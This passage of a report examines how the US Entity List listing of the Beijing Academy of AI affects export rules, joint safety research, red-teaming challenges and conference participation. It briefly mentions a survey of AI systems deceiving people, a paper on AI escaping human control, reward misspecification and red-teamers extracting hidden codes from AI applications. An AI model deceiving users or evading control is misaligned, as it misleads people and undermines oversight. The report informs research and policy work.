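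This protects the results of research but not everything that goes into it. A team that uses a company's confidential software in an open project can share its findings with BAAI, but not the software. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff of the same limit on equipment, materials and proprietary information. The protection ends if the researchers decide to keep a result private.

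That last condition is a problem for AI safety researchers who study dangerous abilities. They often have good reasons to withhold part of what they find, such as the prompts that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen, so they may not be able to stay within the exclusion. Other computer scientists can usually do so by publishing everything.

The listing doesn't forbid Americans from reading BAAI's papers, running its test suite or building products on its BGE models. The EAR control what leaves the United States or moves between foreign countries, and none of these activities sends anything to BAAI.

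### Open and closed model weights

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Openly released weights count as published, so American researchers and BAAI may share them with each other.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control left out open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. It formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

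Even after the removal of the special category, an American company most likely needs a licence to send closed weights to BAAI. Unpublished weights are probably now ordinary software or technology, and BAAI's entry requires a licence for ordinary items too. BIS had placed the old category among its technology controls, which suggests that it would still regard weights as technology.

### Work on shared standards

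Engineers who write technical standards have a separate exclusion. Under section 734.10, software and technology released for a "standards-related activity" are not subject to the EAR if they are low-sensitivity, which includes anything labelled EAR99, and if the standard is public or intended for publication. Fenwick's *U.S. Government Removes Export Control Barriers for U.S. Companies Participating* confirms that releasing qualifying information to restricted parties does not require a licence.

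This means that in a working group like the one BAAI's Lin Yonghua chaired, an American member could share unpublished test methods with her, as long as the methods were for the standard and met the sensitivity condition.

The allowance for standards work could arguably also cover a joint American and Chinese protocol for testing models for dangerous abilities, if the partners meant to publish it. The regulations define a standard broadly, as a document that gives rules, guidelines or technical characteristics for common and repeated use, and the definition includes procedures for checking that products comply. A private test of one model that is not part of developing a standard almost certainly would not qualify.

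### How the SDN list differs

People often confuse the Entity List with the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list), which doesn't include BAAI. This confusion led to a dispute over Chinese participation in NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

The Treasury uses the SDN list to cut people and organisations off from business with Americans. Americans must freeze any of a listed party's property they hold, and they generally may not pay it, accept payment from it or provide it with services. These duties apply to American citizens wherever they live. If BAAI were on the SDN list, an American society that reviewed its papers for a fee or sold conference tickets to its staff would need an exemption or the Treasury's permission.

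The Entity List controls items but does not restrict most services or payments. An American may teach a public course at BAAI, review its papers or sell its staff conference tickets, as long as no controlled item is transferred. An American citizen at a university in Oxford may generally send software of British origin and content to BAAI, because whether the EAR apply depends mostly on the item rather than the sender's nationality.

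The EAR restrict a few activities by Americans even when they send nothing, including work connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and certain military-intelligence users (Section 734.5). BIS did not mention intelligence work when it listed BAAI, so this provision probably doesn't affect ordinary joint research.

### Renting out computing power

BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud, unlike shipping a computer, was not subject to the EAR. Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS also did not consider it an export when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

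A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese users from getting around the chip controls by renting computers in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to customers headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

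Testing a model normally takes far less. Even the 112 servers on which BAAI and China Telecom trained one family of models would total only about 4.5 million units, assuming the usual eight chips in each. The new rule could stop BAAI from renting a large foreign cluster for training, but it is unlikely to affect a joint safety test. The rule applies to whoever exports the chips or changes their use abroad, so it probably doesn't cover a university that already has a cluster in the United States.

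### A joint safety test, step by step

Suppose a team at an American university wants to work with BAAI to test whether one of BAAI's open models could help someone make a biological weapon.

A team can download BAAI's model weights without a licence, because BAAI has published them and the team sends nothing to China. The team also doesn't need a licence to retrain the model and post the new version online. Emailing the new version only to BAAI could require one, unless the team intends to publish it.

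**Researchers may write a paper with BAAI without a licence if they intend to publish what they share.** Section 734.7 expressly allows them to send manuscripts, datasets and algorithms to foreign co-authors for this purpose. A problem arises if the model they are testing gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. The team would rightly leave those details out of the paper, but might want to send them to BAAI so that it could fix the model. Because the details would no longer be intended for publication, sending them might need a licence, depending on whether they count as technology. A general warning that the model failed the test probably wouldn't count, but an unpublished method for fixing the model probably would.

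**A team needs a licence to send BAAI unpublished test software that it plans to keep private.** Evaluators often keep tests private because a test loses its value once developers can train their models on the questions. If the software came out of the project and the team intends to release it, the exclusion for fundamental research should cover an early copy for BAAI, and posting the software online first would remove any doubt. The team already has BAAI's model, so it could also avoid the problem by keeping the software, running the tests itself and sharing only results it means to publish.

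**It is unclear whether researchers may give BAAI access to computing power.** An account that only lets BAAI's researchers run public software on a university machine is probably allowed under the 2009 and 2014 opinions. But university machines usually hold other people's unpublished code and licensed programs, and letting BAAI download any of these would be an export. The American team could instead run the experiments for BAAI. Using BAAI's own computers carries a different risk, because the EAR forbid people to use an item they know was exported illegally.

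**Researchers may speak freely in Beijing if the event is open or the material is already public.** University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* applies this rule to information released at an open conference "anywhere", so BAAI's annual conference should qualify. The rule doesn't cover unpublished methods presented at a closed workshop or discussed in detail over dinner. Taking a laptop to China is an export to China, but not to BAAI unless BAAI receives the laptop or its contents.

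**The EAR allows a researcher to let BAAI pay for the trip,** because a flight and a hotel room are not items going to BAAI. The researcher may have to report the support to the university or to a federal agency that funds the research. These reporting duties apply to many kinds of foreign support and would exist without the listing.

### The same project from Europe or Singapore

A team outside the United States faces fewer restrictions. Test software written in Paris or Singapore is generally outside the EAR if it contains little or no controlled American software. Using published American tools, such as the open-source libraries that most AI researchers use, doesn't change that. But an unpublished American program remains subject to the EAR, and the team would need a licence to pass it on to BAAI.

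| Step | American university | European or Singaporean university |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading BAAI's open weights | Free | Free |
| Writing a paper together | Free if the partners intend to publish what they share | Free on the same terms, and usually also for private findings of the team's own |
| Sending unpublished test software | Licence needed, unless the team intends to publish it | Usually free if the team wrote it; licence needed if it is American |
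| Giving access to computing power | Uncertain | Uncertain; a test-sized amount is probably free |
| Speaking in Beijing | Free at open events or with public material | Free on the same terms, and usually also with the team's own unpublished work |
| Letting BAAI pay for travel | Free under the EAR | Free under the EAR |

Foreign teams must also obey their own export laws. Under section 734.12, complying with one country's rules does not excuse a team from complying with another's. The European Union and Singapore each have their own lists of controlled goods and technology, and can require permission for unlisted items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Neither adopts the US Entity List as such. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons could raise questions under these laws, whoever the foreign partner was.

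Singaporean universities now have another reason to be careful about working with BAAI. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, with an exclusion for many American-owned users. A university that needs BIS licences for its own chips may not want to explain even a lawful BAAI project to the agency.

### Organisations that BAAI owns

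At present, the listing applies to BAAI and the other organisations that BIS has named, including BAAI's neighbour Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. It doesn't automatically apply to companies that BAAI owns.

The Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2025, would change this by extending Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, in total, by one or more listed organisations. Footnote 4 restrictions would apply to such a company even if only one of its listed owners was subject to them. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

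The rule would matter for BAAI mainly if the academy held large stakes in start-ups or other subsidiaries. It would not cover a company merely because former BAAI researchers founded it. It also would not cover Tsinghua, Peking University or the other members of CnAISDA, since working with BAAI or belonging to the same network doesn't give BAAI ownership of them. But a foreign partner would have to find out who owned a Chinese start-up before sending it anything, and public records don't always make this clear.

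### Penalties, and why lawyers advise caution

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent. The Act set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away an offender's right to export. If the offender is a university, this would affect every laboratory there that ships samples or equipment abroad.

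These penalties make caution reasonable even where the rules seem to permit the work. A professor who turns BAAI down may lose an interesting project, but the university's lawyers have to consider the risk to all its other exports and its federal funding. The university is also unlikely to get much credit if the project goes well.

The exclusions are also hard to administer because they depend on what researchers intend to publish, and researchers change their minds. A lawyer can approve slides in advance but not answers to unexpected questions. Telling a professor not to go is much easier than explaining what the professor may discuss. A professor who went also couldn't plausibly claim ignorance afterwards, because BIS's accusation against BAAI is public.

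Universities and companies commonly use software that checks partners' names against several government lists at once, and a match may stop a payment or an invitation before anyone checks which list it came from. BAAI's entry includes "Zhiyuan" as an alias. Other Chinese organisations, including the robot maker AgiBot, use names spelled the same way in Roman letters, so the software may also flag partners unconnected to BAAI.

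Lawyers also have to allow for changes in BIS's position. BIS treated cloud computing as outside the EAR for more than a decade, but its November 2026 rule included what Morrison Foerster called "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some past arrangements with Chinese customers had been lawful. A university that relies on an old opinion might find that BIS now reads it differently. Under Section 734.6, researchers can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on their own case. This is the safest way to settle a doubt, but it may not be worth the trouble for a small project.

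The best-documented example of this caution is in standards work. After BIS listed several Chinese technology companies, American and other firms took less part in standards groups that included them, according to the National Law Review's *Recent Regulatory Developments*. In September 2022, BIS allowed standards dealings with Entity List members, but not with other restricted parties. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* reports that BIS later found this allowance too narrow and concluded that it was "curtailing U.S. involvement in legitimate standards-related activities". In July 2024, BIS removed qualifying standards work from the EAR. Part 734 has no similar exclusion for AI safety testing, so researchers who want to share private tests with BAAI must fit them into the standards allowance or apply for a licence.

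## What happened to joint research with the academy?

BAAI has continued its open-source work with foreigners since March 2025, and its chairman has advised on at least one international safety paper. But Singapore's government, which used BAAI as its Chinese partner in a safety exercise in 2024, chose another Chinese organisation when it repeated the exercise in 2026. No one appears to have published a count of BAAI's papers with foreign authors before and after the listing, so the evidence consists of individual cases and statistics on research collaboration between countries.

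### Papers with foreign authors

The best recent example is *AI Deception*, a long survey from November 2025 of how AI systems mislead people. Peking University researchers led the project. They count a system as deceptive if its output gives someone a false belief and that person's response benefits the system, regardless of intent. The contributors included researchers from Oxford, Stanford, Johns Hopkins, ETH Zürich, Microsoft and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Two came from the Safe AI Forum, which organised the Beijing dialogue of March 2024, and one listed both Peking University and Anthropic as affiliations.

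The survey's eleven senior advisers include two Oxford professors, Robert Trager and Philip Torr. Two others, listed under Peking University, have the same names as BAAI's chairman and its head, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, appears as an independent researcher, so a search of the affiliations for BAAI would miss all three.

Huang is a Peking University professor and also left BAAI off his 2021 paper on how AI might escape human control, so its absence here may not be concealment. Wang's affiliation is harder to explain, unless he also has a post at the university or the adviser is someone else with the same name. Advising is also a loose form of cooperation and may involve little more than commenting on a draft.

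BAAI's own papers reveal less about foreign partners. *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (Cao, Tan et al., July 2025) describes a BAAI model for controlling robots, whose four research leads included Huang, Wang and vice president Lin Yonghua. *FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue et al., September 2025) presents tests, run on BAAI's platform, of models that reason step by step before they answer. Both papers list contributors without their institutions, but the work looks mostly in-house. Neither paper is chiefly about catastrophic risk, although Qin and colleagues hoped their results would help with "risk control and behavioral monitoring".

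Western researchers have continued to write about safety and governance with people at other Chinese institutions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., January 2026) has authors from Oxford, Cambridge, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua, Concordia AI and the Shanghai Institute for International Studies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. BAAI is not among the 18 institutions behind the summit paper, but this is only weak evidence of exclusion because summit diplomacy was never its specialty.

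Joint safety papers with BAAI may have been rare before the listing too, so finding only a few today wouldn't by itself show a decline. BAAI's documented safety work with foreigners consisted mostly of meetings, standards and testing. Singer and colleagues include BAAI among the CnAISDA members that had done substantial work on safety evaluations, but add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

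### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a red-teaming challenge (attacking models to find their faults) in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) names nine partner institutes from nine Asian countries, with BAAI as the partner for China.

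The organisers wanted to know how easily language models produce cultural stereotypes. IMDA worked with the partner institutes to find experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The experts met online to agree on which stereotypes mattered most in their countries. Then 54 of them spent half a day in Singapore questioning the models, in English and in a language of their own region. They posed as ordinary users rather than attackers and did not know which model they were using.

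The experts flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In 86 per cent of the accepted cases, the expert needed only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which Chinese city is the richest, worked particularly well. Prompts in regional languages produced 69 per cent of the accepted cases, which suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English. However, IMDA warns that the experts' language skills partly explain the gap. Another 308 people took part online in December.

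The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. IMDA gave each country three of the four, so the Chinese team must have tested at least one American model. The model companies had agreed to the exercise. That same autumn, Humane Intelligence ran a similar challenge with the US standards agency NIST. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. BAAI was therefore helping to test American models alongside a partner that also worked for the US government a few months before BIS listed the academy.

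IMDA published its results in February 2025 and said it would continue working with its partners. It held the second challenge in January 2026, but IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) does not list BAAI as a partner this time.

| | 2024 challenge | 2026 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese partner | BAAI | Concordia AI |
| Japanese partner | University of Tokyo | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| IMDA's co-organiser | Humane Intelligence | Terra Systems, an IT and security company |
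| Partner institutes | 9 | 14 |
| Experts in Singapore | 54 | More than 80 |
| Fault tested | Cultural stereotypes | Leaks of confidential data |
| Underlying models | Claude, Llama, Aya, SEA-LION | Gemma, SEA-LION |

The other seven institutes from 2024 all returned. IMDA gave no reason for replacing BAAI or the University of Tokyo. The Japanese change shows that IMDA sometimes switched partners for reasons unrelated to the Entity List. It may have wanted safety specialists in both countries, since Concordia AI and Japan's institute fit that description better than their predecessors.

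The law probably did not require IMDA to drop BAAI. Each partner nominated five people, who came to Singapore and tried to extract a hidden code from seven simulated applications. The organisers had built the applications on models with published weights. Partners also helped check translations of the challenges beforehand, so IMDA may have had to share unpublished material with them. However, material written in Singapore is usually outside the EAR.

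If the listing mattered, it was more plausibly because it made officials cautious. The second challenge included training in how to break into AI applications, and officials might have been uncomfortable giving it to an institute that the United States accuses of defence work. But BAAI may also have declined an invitation, or never received one because the subject had changed. Singapore lost the academy as a partner but still had Chinese testers.

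### Open-source software and models

BAAI's open-source ties have survived better, as the EAR's exclusion for published software would suggest. On 7 June 2025, ten weeks after the listing, Beijing hosted PyTorch Day China (2025), a conference for PyTorch users. PyTorch, which began at Meta, is free software that many AI researchers around the world use to build their models. People registered through the BAAI Conference website, and Lin gave a talk on FlagOS, BAAI's open-source software for running models on chips from different manufacturers.

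The PyTorch Foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, which publishes a guide to the export rules, so the organisers presumably knew they could work with BAAI in public.

Lawful cooperation with BAAI can also work against the aims of US policy. FlagOS makes it easier to move a model from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones, which reduces China's dependence on the hardware that BIS controls, and foreign programmers can still help improve it.

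Foreigners can still download BAAI's models from Hugging Face. Private storage there would be riskier, because Hugging Face is an American company and might need a licence to let BAAI download even its own unpublished files. BAAI can safely publish finished work on the site, but using it to develop unpublished work with foreign partners would be unwise.

Open-source activity is a poor measure of joint research because a company in Germany can build a product on BAAI's BGE models without contacting BAAI. Conference talks are also a poor measure, since a talk need not lead to a project.

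### A decline that began in 2019

American and Chinese researchers were already working together less when BIS listed BAAI in 2025. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a database of academic literature, and used the authors' affiliations to map which countries worked together and how that changed. Marina Zhang, who led the study at the University of Technology Sydney, told The Wire China that collaboration between the United States and China peaked in 2019.

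Zhang and colleagues divide the period into four phases. Western countries led the network until 2009, and China became a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Cooperation peaked from 2017 to 2021, despite growing political strain. Since 2022 the network has been separating into two clusters, one around each country.

The study is useful as background but can't measure what happened to BAAI, because it tracks countries rather than individual institutes. It includes at most nine months of publications after the listing, and many of those papers would have been under way before March 2025. AI researchers also post much of their work online without publishing it in a journal, and the Web of Science may miss some of it.

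*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, a broader study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses more than seven million papers on 74 technologies, including AI. It also shows a peak in 2016, when nearly half of China's international research collaborations involved American scientists. The share has since fallen to just over a quarter, though the United States is still China's largest research partner.

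ASPI also adjusts for the enormous growth in the number of papers. It calculates the "intensity" of collaboration between two countries, A and B, as

I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R(A) × R(B))

C is the amount of joint work, and R(A) and R(B) are the two countries' total research outputs. A paper counts for less in C if it also has authors from other countries. If joint work stayed constant while both countries doubled their output, the intensity would fall by half. On this measure, US-China collaboration has drifted back towards its 2005 level.

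Both studies draw on the Web of Science, so they are not fully independent. Neither establishes why cooperation fell. ASPI attributes much of the decline to US security policies, which tightened at about the same time. But the pandemic began immediately after the peak and stopped most travel between the two countries.

*AI entanglements*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, identified 36,951 AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both China and Europe. About 47 per cent involved Britain. European and Chinese researchers wrote more than twice as many papers together in 2021 as in 2017, so European cooperation was growing while American cooperation declined. A fall in BAAI's joint papers with Europeans after 2025 would therefore be more surprising than a fall in those with Americans, though ASPI found that Britain's collaboration with China levelled off from 2021.

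Safety and governance research might also be an exception to the American decline. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that cooperation in the field "intensified" even as the two governments pulled apart. Li cites a glossary of AI terms that Brookings and Tsinghua updated in January 2026, and the first Singapore Consensus, which had 88 signatories from 11 countries. These examples show that cooperation has survived, but Li gives no count showing that it grew. Li mentions BAAI only as a founder of CnAISDA, which was set up before the listing.

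### Caution among American academics

In April 2026 The Wire China, a news magazine, interviewed researchers about working with Chinese colleagues. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, had seen "very few, if any, collaborations" between the United States and China. He said people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university, who asked not to be named, does only public research but is still very careful with Chinese colleagues. He said, "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side."

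This is good evidence of over-compliance, because giving a talk on published work is lawful even at BAAI. It is weaker evidence of how much research has stopped, because Ren was describing his own experience, and the publication data show that many Americans still write papers with Chinese partners. The magazine was also reporting on a heated dispute over Chinese participation in the NeurIPS conference. None of the researchers it quotes mentions BAAI, and their caution extends to Chinese universities in general.

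Researchers also had other reasons to be careful. The China Initiative, which the Justice Department began during the first Trump administration, was supposed to target economic espionage, but according to ASPI it at first mainly prosecuted academics for failing to report ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022, but scientists of Chinese descent in particular have reason to remember it. A researcher who works with BAAI today has to consider how a prosecutor might later interpret an omission on a grant application.

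ASPI reports that Congress has pushed to revive the programme. Any bill on research with China that the present Congress doesn't pass will lapse when its term ends in January 2027, though members can reintroduce it. Even a bill that never becomes law can discourage a multi-year project, because the partners can't be sure the work will remain legal or eligible for federal money.

Visa restrictions have made it harder for Chinese scientists to visit or study in the United States. The unnamed professor told The Wire China that his department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, which he attributed to the chilling effect. This probably matters for future cooperation, since former students and supervisors often keep writing papers together. MERICS found a similar pattern in Europe, where joint papers depended more on individual researchers than on agreements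 between institutions.

Public funding for joint research has also shrunk outside the United States. British government funding for research projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, according to ASPI. Australian Research Council funding for projects with Chinese partners fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Both declines happened before the listing and affected Chinese institutes whether or not they were on the Entity List.

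### Separating the listing from the wider decline

Simply comparing BAAI's joint papers in 2024 and 2026 would exaggerate the effect of the listing, because many other restraints were already in force. A better test would compare BAAI with similar Chinese institutes that BIS had not listed. Visa rules, grant conditions and the memory of the China Initiative affect BAAI and the unlisted institutes alike, while the licence requirement affects only BAAI.

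Suppose BAAI published 20 papers with American authors in the two years before the listing and 8 in the two years after. If similar institutes went from 20 to 14 over the same period, the general decline would account for about six of the twelve missing papers. The listing could explain the other six. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real ones.)

Researchers could compare BAAI's partners by country to help distinguish the effect of legal restrictions from that of caution. American universities face the strictest rules. If the number of joint papers fell further than expected only with American partners, legal restrictions could be the reason, though Americans might also be more cautious. A similar extra fall with European partners would point towards caution, because the law restricts much less in Europe.

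Such a study would need to track individual researchers as well as the institute's name. Many BAAI scholars also work at universities and could continue the same projects while leaving BAAI off their papers. The count would then show a loss of cooperation when only the affiliation had changed. *AI Deception* shows how easily a search by affiliation could miss people connected with BAAI.

Choosing comparison institutes would also be difficult. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the obvious candidate, but it does more safety research than BAAI and was already becoming more prominent. It may also have gained partners who left BAAI because of the listing. The listing would then have increased its joint work while reducing BAAI's, and the gap between them would overstate the loss of cooperation with China.

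## Do foreign researchers still attend the academy's conference, and can its staff take part abroad?

Foreign scientists still speak at the BAAI Conference. In both years since the listing, Turing Award winners from Canada or the United States have given keynotes. Staff of the leading American AI companies spoke there in 2023 and 2024, but it is less clear whether they still take part.

BAAI's researchers may lawfully present published work at almost any conference abroad. But in March 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS announced a rule that seemed to exclude many Chinese institutions. Chinese scientific bodies started a boycott in response and continued it even though NeurIPS withdrew the rule within days.

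A month after the listing, The Wire China (2025) expected it to make international work on AI's risks harder. BAAI's conference is a reasonable place to look for this effect because it takes place every June and BAAI tends to publicise its foreign guests.

### The 2025 conference

The 2025 conference opened in Beijing on 6 June. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta gave keynotes, according to Beijing Daily. Bengio had already met BAAI's leaders at the Beijing dialogue of March 2024.

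Beijing Daily does not say whether either man attended in person. Three months later, Sutton spoke by video at another Chinese event, the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai, which had 550 guests from 16 countries, according to the Shanghai government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025). So even if he also spoke at BAAI's conference by video, he wasn't necessarily avoiding the academy.

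Both men work in Canada, so their keynotes are weak evidence of how American institutions reacted. The EAR restrict them less than they restrict Americans, and Canadian universities depend much less on US federal money than American ones do.

Joseph Sifakis, another Turing Award winner, spoke about AI in industry at an event BAAI hosted at the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum, a technology gathering in Beijing, according to SUSTech's *Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis*. PyTorch Day China also gave foreign programmers a reason to come to Beijing that June. It took place in person the day after BAAI's conference opened.

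Safety was less visible in the official account than it had been in 2023 and 2024. Beijing Daily doesn't mention a safety forum, and it reports that the mayor's speech was about attracting talent and building an industry. It gives the conference's four themes as basic theory, applications, industrial innovation and the "sustainable development" of AI. The last could have included safety, and Bengio has spent much of the past few years warning about catastrophic risks.

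### The 2026 conference

BAAI held its eighth conference in June 2026. It reported more than 10,000 people on site and over 5 million watching online, in an announcement published by Barchart (2026). BAAI said that Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, "attended in person", but didn't say this about the other Turing Award winner, Andrew Barto, a professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (CGTN, 2026). Barto may well have spoken by video, since BAAI would have had good reason to mention a second laureate in the room.

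Both keynotes dealt with safety. Diffie's was called "Security For AI Agents" (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). HyperAI's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) reports that he argued for confining agents more tightly and for formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program behaves as specified. Barto warned about designers specifying the wrong reward. A system trained on such a reward can score well while doing something its designers never wanted, a basic problem in alignment research.

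BAAI and CGTN both list AI safety among the conference's topics. Neither mentions a separate safety forum or a panel like the one Max Tegmark joined in 2024. BAAI presented some of its own work on risk, including an agent that combines computer simulation with laboratory tests to look for harmful proteins.

The main panel on large models had five members, and only Bo An, a dean at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, came from a foreign institution. The panel discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and BAAI reported that the panelists generally agreed "self-evolving AI" might speed up future progress. In March 2024, BAAI's leaders had signed a statement that no AI system should improve itself without human approval. The two positions are compatible if people approve each improvement, but BAAI's announcement doesn't mention that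 condition. The announcement is publicity material and may leave out anything the panel said about risk.

### Famous professors and company engineers

The table compares the last conference before the listing with the two since. It includes only the people and companies that the organisers or the press named, so staff from a company missing from the table may still have spoken.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
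|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign academics and laureates | Tegmark (MIT); speakers from Stanford and Berkeley | Bengio (Montreal); Sutton (Alberta) | Diffie; Barto (Massachusetts, emeritus); Bo An (Nanyang, Singapore) |
| Leading Western AI companies | OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind | None named | None named |
| AI safety | Separate forum | No forum mentioned | Listed as a topic; main subject of Diffie's keynote |
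| Reported speakers and guests | More than 200 scholars and industry leaders | No total given | More than 200 scholars, and more than 40 company heads and chief scientists |

BAAI's totals are again no help in measuring foreign participation, since it reported "more than 200" experts in 2022, 2024 and 2026 alike.

The names are more informative, and they fit the idea that famous academics still accept BAAI's invitations while staff of American laboratories stay away. In its 2026 announcement, BAAI still promotes the conference by mentioning Sam Altman, who spoke there in 2023. If someone as prominent from an American AI company had spoken in 2026, BAAI would probably have named that person instead.

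This is fairly good evidence that BAAI has lost its most prominent company speakers, but much weaker evidence about ordinary researchers. In 2023 and 2024 many of the laboratories' staff spoke at specialist sessions, which a short press release would probably leave out. The full programmes for 2025 and 2026, with each speaker's employer, would show whether such staff still speak at the conference.

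The four keynote speakers' fame explains their attendance better than retirement does. Barto is an emeritus professor, but Bengio and Sutton still had university posts when they spoke. All four have independent reputations, and none spoke for a leading AI company. A company engineer usually needs permission to give a talk, and the company's lawyers have little to gain by granting it. Government scientists presumably face similar obstacles, but the official accounts of BAAI's conferences since 2023 list no Western government speakers, so there is no obvious decline in their attendance.

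Foreign companies were also avoiding Chinese technology events before the listing. Qu reported in *China’s biggest AI conference kicks off this week* that the number of American sponsors at Shanghai's World AI Conference had fallen since 2019 and that Qualcomm was the only one left. OpenAI did not attend. In *China’s AI event World Intelligence Expo attracts few foreign firms in Tianjin*, Jiang found the same reluctance at a trade exhibition in June 2024. BAAI seems to have been an exception, since OpenAI's staff spoke there in both 2023 and 2024. It therefore had more to lose from the listing than other Chinese hosts, but these speakers might have stopped coming anyway as part of the general trend.

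Shanghai's main safety forum is a rough comparison because BIS hasn't listed its host, Concordia AI, which co-hosted BAAI's safety day in 2023. Concordia AI held the forum in July 2026, during the World AI Conference. Its *AI Safety in China* (2026) lists Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Amandeep Singh Gill, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen as the best-known participants. Nelson is a former White House science official, and Gill is the UN secretary-general's technology envoy. So an international official was willing to join a safety forum in China, though Gill may have spoken by video.

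Concordia AI's headline names include nobody from an American AI company either. If these companies are avoiding Shanghai as well as BAAI, US-China relations or the companies' own commercial worries explain their absence better than the Entity List does. Political support for the Shanghai conference is also growing, and Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026. Foreign safety experts who want to reach Chinese leaders would have good reason to choose Shanghai even if BIS had never listed BAAI.

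### Speaking by video

An American speaker has little legal reason to prefer video, because the rules on what the speaker may tell BAAI's staff are much the same in Beijing as in California. Video does avoid a visa application, a long flight and perhaps an awkward conversation with an employer.

A shift from travel to video would therefore mostly be a sign of caution or convenience, but it would still matter for safety cooperation. A keynote by video reaches the audience just as well. PingWest's transcript of a talk Yann LeCun gave at an earlier BAAI Conference shows that a guest can present a detailed research programme, in his case one for building machines that reason and plan. But informal trust is harder to build by video, because the speaker doesn't have dinner with the hosts or meet a student who might later become a co-author.

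### The NeurIPS rule of March 2026

BAAI's researchers take part abroad mostly by publishing at the large machine-learning conferences. One of these, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, up from just under 9,500 in 2020, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis that The Wire China cites.

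A California foundation runs NeurIPS and has to obey American law wherever the conference meets. On 23 March 2026 it released a handbook for the December conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the foundation wrote that it couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. Previously NeurIPS had refused submissions only from organisations on the SDN list, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

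The handbook linked to a government search tool that authors could use to check their institutions. The tool's database included large Chinese telecoms companies and the AI developers Megvii and CloudWalk. The Wire China understood the ban to also cover collaborators of listed institutions, so a professor at Oxford could have had a paper rejected because of one co-author.

It is unclear whether the rule would have applied to BAAI. The tool, which The Transmitter identifies as the one run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), searches the Treasury's own lists and not the Entity List. A search for BAAI should therefore have found nothing, and an organiser who relied on it would probably have accepted a BAAI paper. But the organisers also wrote that they had to comply with "trade restrictions", which could easily include the Entity List, so an organiser who relied on that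 wording might have rejected the paper. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) gave Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University as examples of sanctioned institutions, and both are on the Entity List.

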